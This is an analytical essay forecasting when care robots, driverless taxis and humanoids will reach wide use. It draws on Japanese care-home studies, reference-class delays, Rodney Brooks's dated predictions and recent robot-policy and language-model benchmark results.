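Wright and the economists can both be right, mainly because they studied different devices. In the 2017 survey, homes with monitors outnumbered homes with non-wearable lifting machines by more than four to one, so the average effect of "robots" was largely the effect of monitors. A monitor stays by the bed and can save a carer a trip to the room, and in a government survey 32% of workers who had used monitors said they made fewer visits to residents' rooms. Hug and Pepper, by contrast, needed a carer's attention the whole time they were in use.

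The two kinds of study also measured different outcomes. A lifting machine can reduce the strain on a carer's back and still take longer than lifting by hand. When Eggleston and colleagues surveyed more than 700 managers in 2020, 87.6% agreed that lifting robots like Hug reduce physical strain. A manager who wants to keep staff may value that, while a carer who has to get six people up before breakfast may care more about the extra minutes. Extra work could explain some of the extra staff in the 2017 data, though nobody has tested this.

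Wright observed one home closely, but another home with wider corridors or more training might have kept Hug. The surveys cover hundreds of homes but don't show whether anyone switched the robots on. A study that recorded staff minutes per resident before and after each device arrived would be more useful to a forecaster than either.

### From RIBA to AIREC

Developers have long been announcing robots that can lift people. In 2009 the Japanese research institute RIKEN and Tokai Rubber Industries presented RIBA, which could carry a person of up to 61 kg in its arms. RIBA-II followed in 2011 and could lift 80 kg and pick someone up from floor level. Press reports said sales would begin in 2015.

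In February 2015 RIKEN instead presented another prototype, Robear, which weighed 140 kg, 90 kg less than RIBA-II. Articles about the future of care still use pictures of it cradling a woman. The project ended in 2015, and according to Wright, Robear never worked in a care home.

The government's New Robot Strategy, published the same month, accepted that developers might build a humanoid able to hold a person in its arms and work almost like a human carer. Its warning that care homes wouldn't be able to afford one was a better forecast than any of the numbers in the document. The strategy recommended cheap devices with only the necessary functions.

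Waseda University is now developing AIREC, a 150 kg humanoid care robot. In a demonstration, it rolled a man onto his side, as carers do to change a nappy or prevent pressure ulcers. Shigeki Sugano, the project's leader, told Reuters in February 2025 that such robots would be ready for care and medical facilities from around 2030 and would initially cost at least ¥10 million.

At the average care worker's 2017 pay of ¥965 an hour, ¥10 million buys about 10,400 hours of work, or roughly five years of a full-time job. If AIREC lasts five years, it would have to do the work of one full-time carer to cover its purchase price. Pay has risen since 2017 and a robot could work nights, so this isn't impossible. The 2030 date looks harder to meet than the price. METI found that much simpler devices took five or six years to develop, so a robot that enters care homes in 2030 would probably need a nearly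 final design by now. Robot-control software is improving much faster than it was when RIBA was developed, but better software doesn't shorten safety trials by much.

China has set a more useful kind of goal, because it requires robots to be used and not just shipped. In June 2025 two ministries began a pilot programme for eldercare robots that runs until 2027. Companies with a robot for private homes have to test it in at least 200 households for at least six months. South Korea's government aims for a million robots across industry and services by 2030. Care is among the intended uses, but the country could meet that goal with factory arms and restaurant trolleys alone.

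### Why need doesn't set the date

Forecasts of need are unusually reliable, because everyone who will be 80 in 2040 is already alive. Official projections made more than a decade ago had Japan short of about 380,000 care workers by 2025, and newer ones have it short of 570,000 by 2040. This need does not guarantee that care robots will arrive by then. The Japanese machine-industry institute JSPMI calls service robots indispensable for coping with an ageing population, but notes that outside a few fields they have not created large markets, and that many businesses launched to sell them have closed.

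A shortage of carers makes a lifting robot more valuable but no easier to build, so a forecast of deployment can't rest on the shortage alone. Need can attract funding, as it did in Japan, but METI's outside reviewers found that the ministry's first programme hadn't had a great impact on society. They blamed a poor understanding of care homes' real problems among both engineers and care staff.

Even robots that work face practical and legal obstacles. Before a trial, developers must test the prototype's safety, satisfy an ethics committee and find a home with suitable residents. METI cited these requirements as the reason only about half the planned trials took place. Exporters face more paperwork, since the United States and many other countries treat care robots as medical devices. A care home also has good reason to leave a lifting robot unused until it knows who is liable if the robot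 drops someone.

Insurance payments were also slow to arrive. Japan's long-term care insurance first rewarded the use of robot technology in 2018, by making it easier for care homes with monitors to earn a bonus for night staffing. In 2021 the government also relaxed the night-staffing rules for these homes. Staff then have to learn to use the devices, and PwC lists a lack of time for training among the main barriers. Some of these stages can overlap, so adding up the delays could overstate the total. But others have to happen in order, because insurers want evidence of benefit, which requires trials, and trials require a safe prototype.

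Economists counter that when workers are scarce, wages rise, and a robot that was too expensive becomes worth buying. In *Demographics and Automation*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2022) found that countries with faster-ageing workforces adopted more industrial robots. Expected demand also gives companies a reason to develop new robots, which may eventually have some of the abilities that current ones lack.

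Wages in Japanese care homes respond only weakly to labor shortages. The government fixes the price of care, so homes can't raise prices to fund higher wages. In 2017 care workers earned ¥63 an hour more than the average minimum wage, although the ratio of job offers to applicants in care work was about twice the national average. Homes can also recruit abroad, and in 2019 Japan created a visa partly for this purpose.

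Government subsidies give care homes some of the incentive to buy robots that higher wages would otherwise provide. A scheme planned for the 2026 fiscal year would cover up to three quarters of the cost, with a limit of ¥1 million for a lifting or bathing aid. With the full subsidy, a home would pay ¥195,000, or about 200 hours of a care worker's 2017 pay, for a typical ¥780,000 lifting machine. If the machine saved an hour of work a week, it would pay for itself in about four years, and sooner if wages rose. But if it took up an extra hour a week, as Hug might have done in Wright's home, higher wages would make it more expensive to use. The labour shortage is therefore a good reason to expect more monitors soon, but it will speed up the spread of lifting robots only once they save carers time.

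## How long robots take to go from demonstration to wide use

The need for a robot reveals little about when it will arrive. A forecaster can learn more from how long earlier robots took to spread, and the usual way to do so is reference-class forecasting. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed it in the 1970s, because people who plan a project tend to think through its details, ignore how similar projects went, and finish late. For robots it works like this:

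1. Choose past robots that resemble the new one, before looking up how long they took.
2. Pick two events that can be dated in every case, and record the years between them.
3. Take the median and the range. Cases that haven't finished stay in, as "at least so many years".
4. Move the estimate up or down if the new robot differs from the old ones in a way that should matter.

### Four robots and their delays

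The table applies the first three steps to four kinds of robot. A convincing demonstration means the robot did the whole job by itself in a realistic setting. Paid service means customers paid for the robot or its work, and nobody on site was operating it. Wide use means at least a million robots of that kind are at work worldwide. The share of possible users who have a robot would be a better measure, but nobody knows, for example, how many warehouses could use one.

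| Robot | Convincing demonstration | Paid service | A million at work | Years from demonstration to paid service | Years from demonstration to a million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factory arms | 1959 | 1961 | about 2008 | 2 | 49 |
| Robot vacuums | 1996 | 2001 | about 2005 | 5 | 9 |
| Warehouse robots | about 2004 | about 2006 | by 2025 | 2 | 21 |
| Driverless taxis | 2007 | 2020 | not yet | 13 | at least 19 |

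The first factory arm was Unimate, which General Motors tried out at a die-casting plant in New Jersey. Electrolux showed a prototype robot vacuum on BBC television in 1996, but most of the first million robot vacuums were iRobot's Roombas. Kiva Systems developed the warehouse robots that carry shelves to human pickers. Amazon bought Kiva in 2012 and announced its millionth robot, counting all kinds, in 2025. The demonstration for driverless taxis is a 2007 race on mock city streets, run by DARPA, the American defence research agency, in which six cars finished with nobody aboard.

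The median delay from demonstration to paid service is 3.5 years, with a range of 2 to 13 years. The three robots that have reached a million took a median of 21 years from demonstration to do so, with a range of 9 to 49 years.

Leaving out driverless taxis would make robots look faster than they are, because the unfinished cases tend to be the slow ones. The roboticist Rodney Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, put the fleet of Waymo, the American market leader, at 1,500 cars in May 2025. By November 2026 it had 4,488, as Rivers reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026). If the fleet kept doubling every year, as it roughly has, Waymo alone would pass a million in 2034, or 27 years after the race. The median of all four cases would then be 24 years:

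(21 + 27) / 2 = 24.

If taxis turned out slower than factory arms, it would be 35.

With only four cases, if the next robot is no more likely to be fast or slow than these were, it has a one-in-five chance of being faster than the fastest and a one-in-five chance of being slower than the slowest. There is therefore a 40% chance that it will fall outside even a range as wide as 9 to 49 years.

### Driverless cars

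Driverless cars are the most useful of the four cases because they rely on learned software and must be safe around the public. Their missed dates are also the best documented.

In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, Brooks recalls first seeing a talk about a self-driving car on a freeway near Munich in 1987. In 2012 he rode in one of Google's self-driving cars onto Highway 101 and safely back to the office. The technology looked nearly finished to many people, and companies began to announce deployment dates.

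In September 2016 Lyft's president, John Zimmer, wrote that self-driving cars would provide most of Lyft's rides within five years. Ford had just promised a ride-hailing car without a steering wheel for 2021. General Motors told investors in 2017 that it would launch driverless taxis in big cities in 2019. In April 2019 Elon Musk predicted more than a million Tesla robotaxis on the road the following year. None of this happened on time, and Ford closed its self-driving venture in 2022. Brooks keeps a list of twenty such predictions by executives, all from 2017 or earlier. The deadlines for eighteen of them had passed by January 2026, and he judged that none had come true.

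Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, was also too optimistic. In 2018 it agreed to buy up to 20,000 Jaguars, which it expected to be enough for a million trips a day. Eight years later it has less than a quarter as many cars. According to the forecasting service FutureSearch, a spokesperson said in November 2026 that Waymo was providing "over half a million" trips a week, about a fourteenth of the rate it had expected.

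Once Waymo's service worked, it grew tenfold in less than two years, from about 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024 to 250,000 in April 2025 and 500,000 in late March 2026. A forecaster who had extrapolated from the slow years before 2020 would have badly underestimated this growth.

A forecast that extended Waymo's years of fast growth would now be wrong too. Waymo hasn't announced a higher weekly figure since March, and FutureSearch thinks it will almost certainly miss its target of a million rides a week by the end of 2026. Hubbard's *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (2026) found that Waymo's rides rose 50% in the year to September in California, where companies have to report them. That is still fast growth, but much slower than the earlier tenfold rise in 22 months.

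Waymo now runs in 15 American cities (Hong, 2026, *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*). It doesn't seem to be profitable yet. The Alphabet division that includes Waymo and several other businesses lost $2.05 billion in the third quarter on revenue of $372 million. In California, 47.9% of the miles Waymo drove that quarter had no passenger aboard. Expansion therefore depends on investors and lenders, who have supplied $21 billion this year.

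Deployment can also go backwards. On 11 November California barred Waymo from its freeways after cars drove into a closed construction zone (Paoletto, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, 2026). Waymo then stopped freeway rides in all five areas that had them (Aguilar Prieto, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, 2026). It had already halted them for more than two months earlier in the year. Waymo's cars have driven themselves around cities for six years, but they still can't be trusted at high speed around construction zones, which are common.

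### How driverless is a driverless taxi?

The cars also need remote help from people. Waymo (2026) says that it had about 70 remote agents on duty in February for 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43 cars. About half of the agents work in the Philippines, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). When the software can't determine what to do, the car sends an agent a question, such as which of several possible paths to take. Waymo says that the software drives throughout. It told Congress that it had never used remote driving on the road, though some staff could make a stopped car move forward at 2 mph, according to Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026).

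Brooks thinks this falls well short of what companies promised. He points out that Waymo also pays gig workers about $20 a time for jobs such as closing a door that a passenger left open. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars sent requests for confirmation at dark traffic lights faster than staff could answer them, and blocked the junctions while they waited.

How often the cars need help is less clear. In January Brooks wrote that it was believed to be every few miles. Waymo's filings for the third quarter, which Hubbard analysed, list 161,824 stops for remote assistance in 33.3 million miles:

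33,300,000 / 161,824 ≈ 206 miles per stop.

That is about four stops per hundred rides. "Every few miles" no longer seems to describe how often a Waymo gets stuck. Brooks's figure could still have been right if it included help that a car receives without stopping, which the filings may leave out.

Whether these taxis count as driverless depends on what the forecast is for. A forecast of jobs can treat them as nearly driverless, since one agent for every 43 cars is very little labour compared with a driver in each. Brooks is right, though, that the software still cannot handle every situation on the street. Home robots that need an operator for each chore are much further behind, both in the labour they save and in what their software can handle.

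### Brooks's predictions

Few people have predicted robots as carefully as Brooks, who co-founded iRobot and used to run MIT's artificial intelligence laboratory. On 1 January 2018 he published a list of dated predictions and promised to review it every year until 2050. Some events would happen "by" a certain year, and many more "no earlier than" one. Others would not happen in his lifetime, by which he means before 2050. Brooks, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, went through the list again in mid-2026. These are the main entries on driverless taxis and robots:

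| Event | Brooks's date | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | No earlier than 2028 | Waymo runs in 15 cities |
| Driverless taxis that pick up and drop off anywhere within part of a major US city | No earlier than 2032 | Waymo comes close, but Brooks doesn't count it |
| Robot that takes a parcel from a van to inside the front door | Demonstration no earlier than 2025, deployment no earlier than 2028 | Brooks sees no plausible demonstration |
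| Robot that helps elderly people physically with several tasks | No earlier than 2028 | None in use |
| Dexterous robot hands generally available | No earlier than 2030, by 2040 | Open |
| Robot that can get around almost any US home | Demonstration no earlier than 2026, expensive product 2030, affordable product 2035 | Partial demonstrations by Figure and Sunday |

Brooks declared the three 2028 deployment dates correct well ahead of time. For parcels and physical care, he argued that more than eight of the ten years had passed with no visible progress. For taxis, he expected Waymo to double from five cities to ten in 2026, so it would have to quintuple in 2027 to reach fifty.

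Waymo tripled, which was more than Brooks expected. It now needs to grow by a factor of 3.3 in 2027, and the 15 cities it lists as next would bring its total to 30. Brooks will probably still be right, but by a smaller margin than he thought.

His verdict on homes has held up less well. He wrote that nobody had demonstrated a robot able to get around ordinary homes, and that the homes in humanoid videos were film sets with wide, clear walkways. Figure tested in thirty rented homes in September, and Sunday tested in twenty occupied homes in December. Neither test included stairs or showed that a robot could get around *almost any* home, so his demonstration target hasn't been fully met, but it is much closer than it was in the summer.

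### What a "no earlier than" date is worth

A "no earlier than 2028" prediction comes true if the event happens in 2028, in 2090 or never. A forecaster who predicted "no earlier than 2200" for every event would be right about all those that didn't happen before then.

These predictions also lack probabilities, so nobody can score them properly. If Brooks was 90% sure of each of ten predictions and all ten came true, his Brier score would be 0.01, which is excellent. If he was only 60% sure, it would be 0.16. Readers can't tell from the list how sure he was.

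Brooks seems to use his dates both as lower limits and as estimates. He says the 2030 and 2035 dates for home robots are "in real danger" because progress has been slow. Slow progress can endanger an estimate that something will happen around 2030, but not a claim that it won't happen before then. He also calls himself too optimistic about electric cars, having predicted that they wouldn't reach 30% of American sales before 2027. That prediction was correct as a lower limit but far off as an estimate, since electric cars made up less than 8.5% of sales in 2025.

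Brooks's list is not trivial, because he wrote it when powerful people were saying the opposite. General Motors was promising driverless taxis in big cities for 2019, while Brooks predicted that even a restricted service in one major city would come no earlier than 2021, and he was right. Predictions with both an earliest and a latest date are a harder test, and he has done less well on those. He expected tourist flights to the edge of space to become more frequent than weekly between 2022 and 2026, and they haven't. He predicted that the "next big thing" in AI after deep learning would arrive between 2023 and 2027, and he credits large language models with fulfilling this at the start of that period. Of the robot predictions in the table, only the one about dexterous hands has a latest date, and he added "I hope!" to it.

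Whether a prediction has come true also depends on how its terms are defined. When Brooks made his taxi predictions, he meant cars that needed no human help, because that was what companies were promising. He later ruled that Cruise, General Motors' now-defunct service, hadn't been driverless in San Francisco, since people intervened a few percent of the time. In January 2025 he admitted that Waymo's San Francisco service "looks and feels like" the one he had predicted would arrive no earlier than 2032. He still doesn't count it, partly because it relies on remote staff and partly because it is less flexible than a human driver about where it stops. One Waymo recently would not take him to his house, even after he had spent over twenty minutes on the line to customer support.

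For the fifty cities, however, he now accepts remote staff because, he says, "the world has changed out from under me". He still excludes cars with a safety driver in the front.

The relaxed rule makes his own prediction easier to disprove. The strict rule protects his 2032 prediction, which would already have failed, about eight years early, if it also allowed remote help and awkward drop-offs. He gives his reasons openly, and they are fairly good, but a forecaster who decides what counts after seeing the result will usually find that he was roughly right. Writing down a resolution criterion in 2018 would have prevented the argument.

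In 2025 Brooks made another set of predictions, *Five new technology predictions for the next decade*, with no such dates inside the decade. He expects the dexterity of deployed robots to remain "pathetic compared to human hands" beyond 2036, mainly because he thinks training on video leaves out touch. He also expects walking humanoids to remain too dangerous to stand next to unless someone invents a new kind of mechanism. The second prediction could be tested against a safety standard, but the first depends on Brooks's own judgment of what counts as pathetic.

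### Four time scales

Brooks thinks that bad forecasts come from confusing four processes that run at very different speeds.

The first stage is research. A new idea usually takes ten to twenty years to reach a solid laboratory demonstration, and some take much longer. Neural networks began with a 1943 model of the neuron, had a version resembling today's by 1960, and achieved their breakthrough in image recognition in 2012. Once an idea works in the laboratory, major improvements may follow every six months or so.

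Hype about a new technology can build up in months. Deployment at scale comes next and, by one estimate, typically takes twenty years or more for software, which costs nothing to copy, and longer for hardware. The last stage, a change in the whole economy, took more than fifty years of continuous large-scale use for both electrification and container shipping.

Brooks argues that the gold rush in robotics research does not speed up supply chains, customer support or habits. People who see robots improve every six months may mistakenly expect factories and homes to fill up with them at the same pace.

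The four robots in the table fit Brooks's third scale only loosely. Factory arms took 47 years to go from first paid service to a million at work, warehouse robots took about 19, and robot vacuums took about four. Robot vacuums are a clear exception to his rule that hardware takes longer than twenty years. They are the product of his former company, which has put 55 million cleaning robots into homes. The vacuums cost a few hundred dollars, did one easy chore and needed no installation.

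A reader commenting on Brooks's essay asked whether the cycles were getting shorter now that generative AI exists. Brooks answered that this was the "this time is different" mistake, which everyone in his examples had also made. That argument is rather weak, because people can wrongly believe something many times before it becomes true. The table doesn't settle the question. The delay was 49 years for the robot that began in 1959, 9 years for the one that began in 1996, 21 for 2004 and perhaps 27 for 2007. The three later delays are all shorter than the first, but each is longer than the one before it.

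Cheaper parts are one of the better reasons to expect the time from demonstration to wide use to shorten somewhat. Brooks (2025) called this a golden age for robot deployment in the slides for his talk *Getting Robots Deployed at Scale*. Smartphones have made cameras and motion sensors cheap, electric scooters have made strong motors and batteries cheap, and a $3 processor now outperforms the main computer of a robot from fifteen years ago. A company starting today can buy parts that Unimate's makers had to develop. It still has to persuade customers and regulators, and there is no obvious reason for that to take less time than before.

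He also admits he missed some very fast growth. SpaceX had launched its Falcon 9 rocket 46 times by the start of 2018 and 582 times by the start of 2026, growth he puts at 38% a year. He had made no prediction about it, so it does not appear as an error on his scorecard.

### Changing the cases

The 24-year median changes only modestly when one type of robot is left out or measured differently. Leaving out either factory arms or taxis lowers it to 21 years, and leaving out either vacuums or warehouse robots raises it to 27. If the threshold for vacuums is one American household in ten, which they probably reached around 2020, instead of a million worldwide, their delay rises from 9 years to 24, but the median of the four rises only to 25.5.

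The range is much more sensitive to how the delay is measured. With that stricter threshold for vacuums, the shortest delay becomes 21 years, which removes the only evidence for a very fast spread. The starting point matters just as much. Driverless vehicles were already following wires around warehouses in the 1950s, and counting from then, warehouse robots took about seventy years.

A worse problem is that the table includes only robots that succeeded, or are at least still on the market. Robots that lift patients had a good demonstration in 2009, but nobody sells one today. Talking home robots such as Jibo reached customers and then disappeared from the market. Adding these two cases to the table with infinite delays raises the median from 24 years to 38. A third such case, which wouldn't be hard to find, would raise it to 49. The median for successful robots measures only how long wide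 use takes when it happens, so a forecaster also needs to know how often robots fail to reach it.

Optimists usually prefer to compare humanoids with smartphones. About a third of American adults had a smartphone by 2011, according to the Pew Research Center. That was four years after Apple launched the iPhone and seventeen years after IBM sold a touchscreen phone, so the delay depends on which phone counts as the first. If humanoids took four years, they could be widespread by the early 2030s. But a humanoid could injure a child by falling, whereas smartphones posed no such risk and replaced phones people already carried, often with a subsidy from the network.

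Electric cars are closer to humanoids in price, and they show that a technology's age may explain little about how widely it is adopted. In Norway they made up 89% of new car sales in 2024, largely because of taxes on petrol cars. In the United States, where much the same cars were available, their share was less than a tenth of Norway's. Using electric cars as the reference class therefore requires forecasting government policy first. Policy may well matter for humanoids too, since much of the early demand comes from Chinese government buyers.

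Driverless taxis still seem the best single comparison for humanoids that work around people. Both need learned software, remote staff for hard cases, expensive hardware and public trust. The main difference is that a humanoid that runs into trouble while folding a shirt can stop safely, whereas a car on a freeway can't. It therefore seems reasonable to expect the first useful humanoid service to take less than the taxis' 13 years, but not to assume that humanoids will then spread more easily.

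Humanoids have arguably already reached paid service in workplaces, as GXO has been paying for Agility's Digit since 2024. The four robots took 4, 19, 47 and 14 years to go from first paid service to a million at work, where the 14 assumes that Waymo's fleet keeps doubling. The median of 16.5 years would put a million working humanoids around 2040. Bank of America forecasts shipments that would pass a cumulative million in 2029, five years after Digit's first paid job. Only robot vacuums grew that fast, and most of the humanoids shipped so far aren't doing work that would count toward the million.

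## How fast robot skill is improving

The software that controls robots can improve within weeks, while supply chains and customers' habits change slowly. Researchers measure that improvement with benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks that many robot policies attempt under the same rules. Scores have risen so fast in 2026 that researchers are running out of tasks hard enough to tell the best policies apart.

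### How benchmarks wear out

A benchmark can rank two policies only if one fails where the other succeeds. On LIBERO, a set of 40 tasks for a simulated arm, the best policies now succeed almost every time, so a better one would get nearly the same score. New benchmarks are too hard to separate most policies, which score in single digits. Developers also choose different benchmarks, so two policies may have no results in common.

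In *How Much Has Embodied AI Progressed?*, Yang, Goh and colleagues (2026) put four simulated benchmarks on one scale. They gathered 395,092 trials of 44 policies released between December 2022 and October 2026. The trials cover 212 test cases, each a task under particular conditions, so picking up an upright can and picking up one lying flat are separate cases. They call a benchmark saturated once its best policy has an expected score of at least 50% on 90% of the tasks.

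| Benchmark | Released | Test cases | Median difficulty (points) | Months until saturated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO | June 2023 | 40 | 1024 | at most 12 |
| SimplerEnv | May 2024 | 18 | 1471 | 7 or 21, depending on the robot |
| RoboTwin 2.0, clean scenes | June 2025 | 50 | 1524 | 0 |
| RoboTwin 2.0, randomized scenes | June 2025 | 50 | 1932 | 16 |
| RoboDojo | July 2026 | 54 | 2250 | not yet saturated |

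A policy can saturate a benchmark while failing half its attempts at every task, so saturation doesn't mean the benchmark is solved. LIBERO is the only one of the four benchmarks on which a policy has reached a 90% success rate on 90% of the tasks, and that took 21 months.

*RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduced the hardest of the four benchmarks. Its 42 tasks for two robot arms include pouring balls into a vase, inserting tubes into a rack and playing tic-tac-toe. The best specialised policy is expected to succeed at least half the time on 44% of the benchmark's test cases, up from 11% four months earlier.

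### One scale for 44 policies

Of the 44 robot policies, 25 had results on at least two benchmarks. Comparing each of these policies' results across benchmarks shows how much harder one benchmark is than another.

The scale is the Elo scale from chess, with the task as the opponent. Let μ be a policy's general capability, β the difficulty of a task, and γ an adjustment for how well the policy does on that benchmark in particular. Its expected score P on the task then follows from

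P / (1 − P) = 10^((μ + γ − β) / 400).

The left-hand side is the odds of success, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. When a benchmark gives partial credit, P is the average score instead of a probability.

RT-1, the best policy of 2022, has a capability of 1578 points. WALL-OSS-1.0-lite, which the company X Square Robot released in October 2026, has 2078. With no adjustment for the benchmark, the lead of 500 points multiplies the odds of success by

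10^(500 / 400) ≈ 18.

"Eighteen times as capable" means that the newer policy has eighteen times RT-1's odds of success, so its success rate is always less than eighteen times as high. On a task that RT-1 does half the time, the odds rise from 1:1 to 18:1, and the newer policy succeeds about 95% of the time. On a task that RT-1 does 5% of the time, the newer policy succeeds about 48% of the time.

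A gain of 120 points doubles the odds. What that is worth depends on where the policy starts:

| Score now | After one doubling | After three doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18% | 47% |
| 50% | 67% | 89% |
| 90% | 95% | 98.6% |
| 99% | 99.5% | 99.9% |

For a policy that already does well, a doubling of capability roughly halves its failures.

To test the scale, Yang and colleagues took each of the 25 policies with results on several benchmarks, hid its scores on one benchmark, and predicted them from the remaining results. Over 61 such cases, the predicted mean score was off by an average of 6.8 percentage points, compared with 11.9 points when they assumed the policy would do as well as the others had done on the same tasks. This suggests that a general skill carries over from one benchmark to another.

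It carries over least well between one-armed and two-armed robots. Predictions for RoboTwin 2.0 that used only LIBERO results were worse than the simple guess. This weakens the headline comparison, because RT-1 ran only on a one-armed benchmark and WALL-OSS-1.0-lite ran only on a two-armed one. The factor of 18 therefore depends entirely on other policies that link the two groups.

### A sharp bend in June 2026

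A straight line fitted through all 44 policies rises by 171 points a year, or one doubling of capability every 8.5 months. The record score has risen less evenly. From RT-1 until June 2026, it rose by about 70 points a year, or one doubling every 21 months. Since the Chinese-developed policy G0.5 came out, it has risen at about 730 points a year, or one doubling every two months.

The jump also appears in plain scores, so it doesn't come from the statistics alone. On RoboTwin 2.0's randomized scenes, the best mean score stayed at 46% for more than a year, then rose to 76% between August and October 2026. On RoboDojo, it doubled from 21% to 42% within four months.

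Six of the eight best policies use a newer design, the world-action model, which predicts how the scene will change as well as what the robot should do. All six came out in September or October. The top policy is still a vision-language-action model, so the newer design accounts for many of the recent records but not all of them.

If the best score on RoboDojo keeps rising by 730 points a year, robot policies will saturate the benchmark around September 2027, with a 95% interval from April 2027 to January 2028.

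### Language models with no robot training

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-6 Astra, a general language model from OpenAI, on all 42 RoboDojo tasks, 50 times each, in *An Unexpected Robot Policy*. It is the sixth-best policy on the scale, though nobody had trained it for the robot it was controlling.

On each turn, Astra received the instruction, pictures from three cameras, the position of each gripper and a text record of what it had done so far. It replied with a target position for one or both grippers. Ordinary geometric software then worked out how to bend the joints to get there, moved the simulated arms, and reported how far the grippers were from the target. This repeated for up to 100 turns.

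It completed 22.5% of its attempts, while the best of 40 specialised policies on the public leaderboard managed 19.3%. The averages hide very different strengths:

| RoboDojo task | GPT-6 Astra | Best specialised policy |
|---|---|---|
| Arrange the largest number | 60% | 4.7% |
| Align blocks | 50% | 0% |
| Solve an equation | 40% | 0% |
| Pour liquid into a cup | 4% | 42% |
| Build a tower | 2% | 79% |
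| Insert tubes | 0% | 59% |

Astra does best on tasks where the main difficulty is deciding what to do, and worst on tasks that require precise arm movements. In one attempt at a tile game, it chose the correct tile, but it never completed the task. The best specialised policy completed it 90% of the time. While building a tower, Astra knocked over the blocks it had already stacked.

The comparison wasn't quite fair to the specialised policies, because Zhang and colleagues gave only the language models a written description of each task and how it would be scored. But that can't explain Astra's lead over other language models, since GPT-5.5 got the same descriptions and completed only 0.9% of its attempts. GPT-5.5 came out in April and Astra in September, so OpenAI's models went from failing almost every attempt at these tasks to being competitive in five months.

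AI models may have improved at robotics largely as a by-product of getting better at other things. In June, Anthropic wrote that its models' progress with robots had not come from a concerted effort to improve their robotics abilities. If that is still true, robots could keep getting more skilled as general AI improves, even if robotics companies slowed down.

Anthropic reported substantial progress on robotics evaluations in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable 5.2 scored 65% on RoboDojo, against 42% for WALL-OSS-1.0-lite, with partial credit included in both figures. Converted to odds, the scores differ by a factor of about 2.6. That equals about 160 Elo points, or nearly three months of progress at the recent record pace. Yang and colleagues left Fable out of their ratings and trend because Anthropic supplied the score itself and hasn't published results for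 each task.

A language model can also write a robot's program in advance and take no part in running it. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) found that models were more reliable when they worked through code or trained policies than when they commanded each movement. According to EconoTimes' *Claude Opus 5.5 Robot Programs Succeed in 221 of 240 Trials* (2026), a team used Claude Opus 5.5 to develop programs for eight tasks on real robot arms. The programs succeeded in 92% of trials, with no model involved while they ran. This avoids the long pauses while a model thinks, but somebody has to develop a program for each new job.

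Language models that reason well in text can still misjudge physical situations. In *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) tested five Claude models on six everyday situations, first as written descriptions and then as simulations in which the model controlled a robot. The models nearly always behaved well in the written versions, but in simulation the smallest-tier model, Haiku 5.5, brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. The situations were designed to elicit mistakes, so 30% isn't a rate to expect in a home, but a written test alone would have missed the problem.

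### Nine models on real arms

Simulated arms don't sag or drift out of calibration, as real ones can. Zhang and colleagues also tried Astra on real arms, but stopped after its unsafe movements damaged the equipment. A more systematic test came in October from Robocurve, which the start-up accelerator Y Combinator describes as a public benefit corporation that evaluates AI and robots on real-world tasks.

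In *The Bitter Lesson Comes to Robotics*, Leet, Menon and colleagues (2026) connected nine language models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to a pair of real robot arms. The models attempted six tasks adapted from RoboDojo: stacking bowls, putting objects in a safe, sorting objects, capping a pen, packing and pouring fruit, and standing bottles upright. Each model had 20 trials per task, with at most 40 actions per trial. Software limited how far an arm could move at once.

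Models earned partial credit for unfinished tasks. In the safe task, each of the three objects inside was worth 25%, and closing the lid brought the score to 100%. Each trial kept its highest score, even if the model later undid its work. GPT-6 Astra graded the camera footage, including footage of its own trials, which is a reason to have a second grader check the scores.

The best models scored 45% to 48% on average. Most of that score came from steady partial progress, since models rarely finished a task within 40 actions. They usually identified the right next step but took too many moves to complete it. GPT-5.6 Sol, the oldest of the OpenAI models tested, closed its gripper on nothing in 64% of its grasp attempts. The stronger models did so in about a third of theirs.

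When stacking bowls, the stronger models had learned to check whether they were holding one. The bowls were too wide to grip from outside, so the robot had to pinch a thin wall, and its gripper gave almost the same reading with a wall in it as when empty. The stronger models lifted the bowl a little to check, while the weaker ones often let go of bowls they were already holding and tried again. All five stronger models stacked the bowls in at least 70% of trials, and none of the four weaker ones managed more than 25%.

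These scores depend heavily on the action limit. Leet and colleagues cite another study in which Astra could also write its own programs. It succeeded at least 80% of the time in seven of eight set-ups on the same kind of arm, but needed tens of minutes and tens of dollars. A limit of forty actions is sensible when the job needs to be done soon, but a model that scores low under it may still be able to do the task.

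Speed and cost improved quickly as well, though in different models. Between July and September, the top speed rose from 12 completed steps an hour to 54, and the lowest cost fell from $2.36 a step to $0.38. But the fastest model cost $4.51 a step, and the cheapest took over four minutes a step. The highest scorer, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, was the slowest, at more than eight minutes a step. It sometimes reasoned for so long while holding the robot's arms out that one arm overheated.

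### Why a percentage can't keep doubling

Leet and colleagues fitted an exponential curve to the record scores from July to October and found that performance doubled every 53.9 days (95% interval 36 to 60 days). The interval is wide partly because Argon beat the previous record holder by only 0.13 percentage points, so chance may have decided whether it set a record.

Argon's score of 48.4% can double only once. After another 54 days, the curve would be at 97%, and 54 days later it would be at 194%. The odds of success have no such ceiling:

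| Doublings from October's record | If the score doubles | If the odds double |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 48% | 48% |
| 1 | 97% | 65% |
| 2 | 194% (impossible) | 79% |
| 3 | 387% (impossible) | 88% |
| 4 | 774% (impossible) | 94% |

At low scores, the score and the odds of success are nearly equal, which is why an exponential curve can fit the early months well. Going from 12% to 24% multiplies the odds by 2.3, from 24% to 48% by 2.9, and from 48% to 96% by 26. A forecaster who expects the score to double once more therefore expects a much larger improvement than any the models have made so far.

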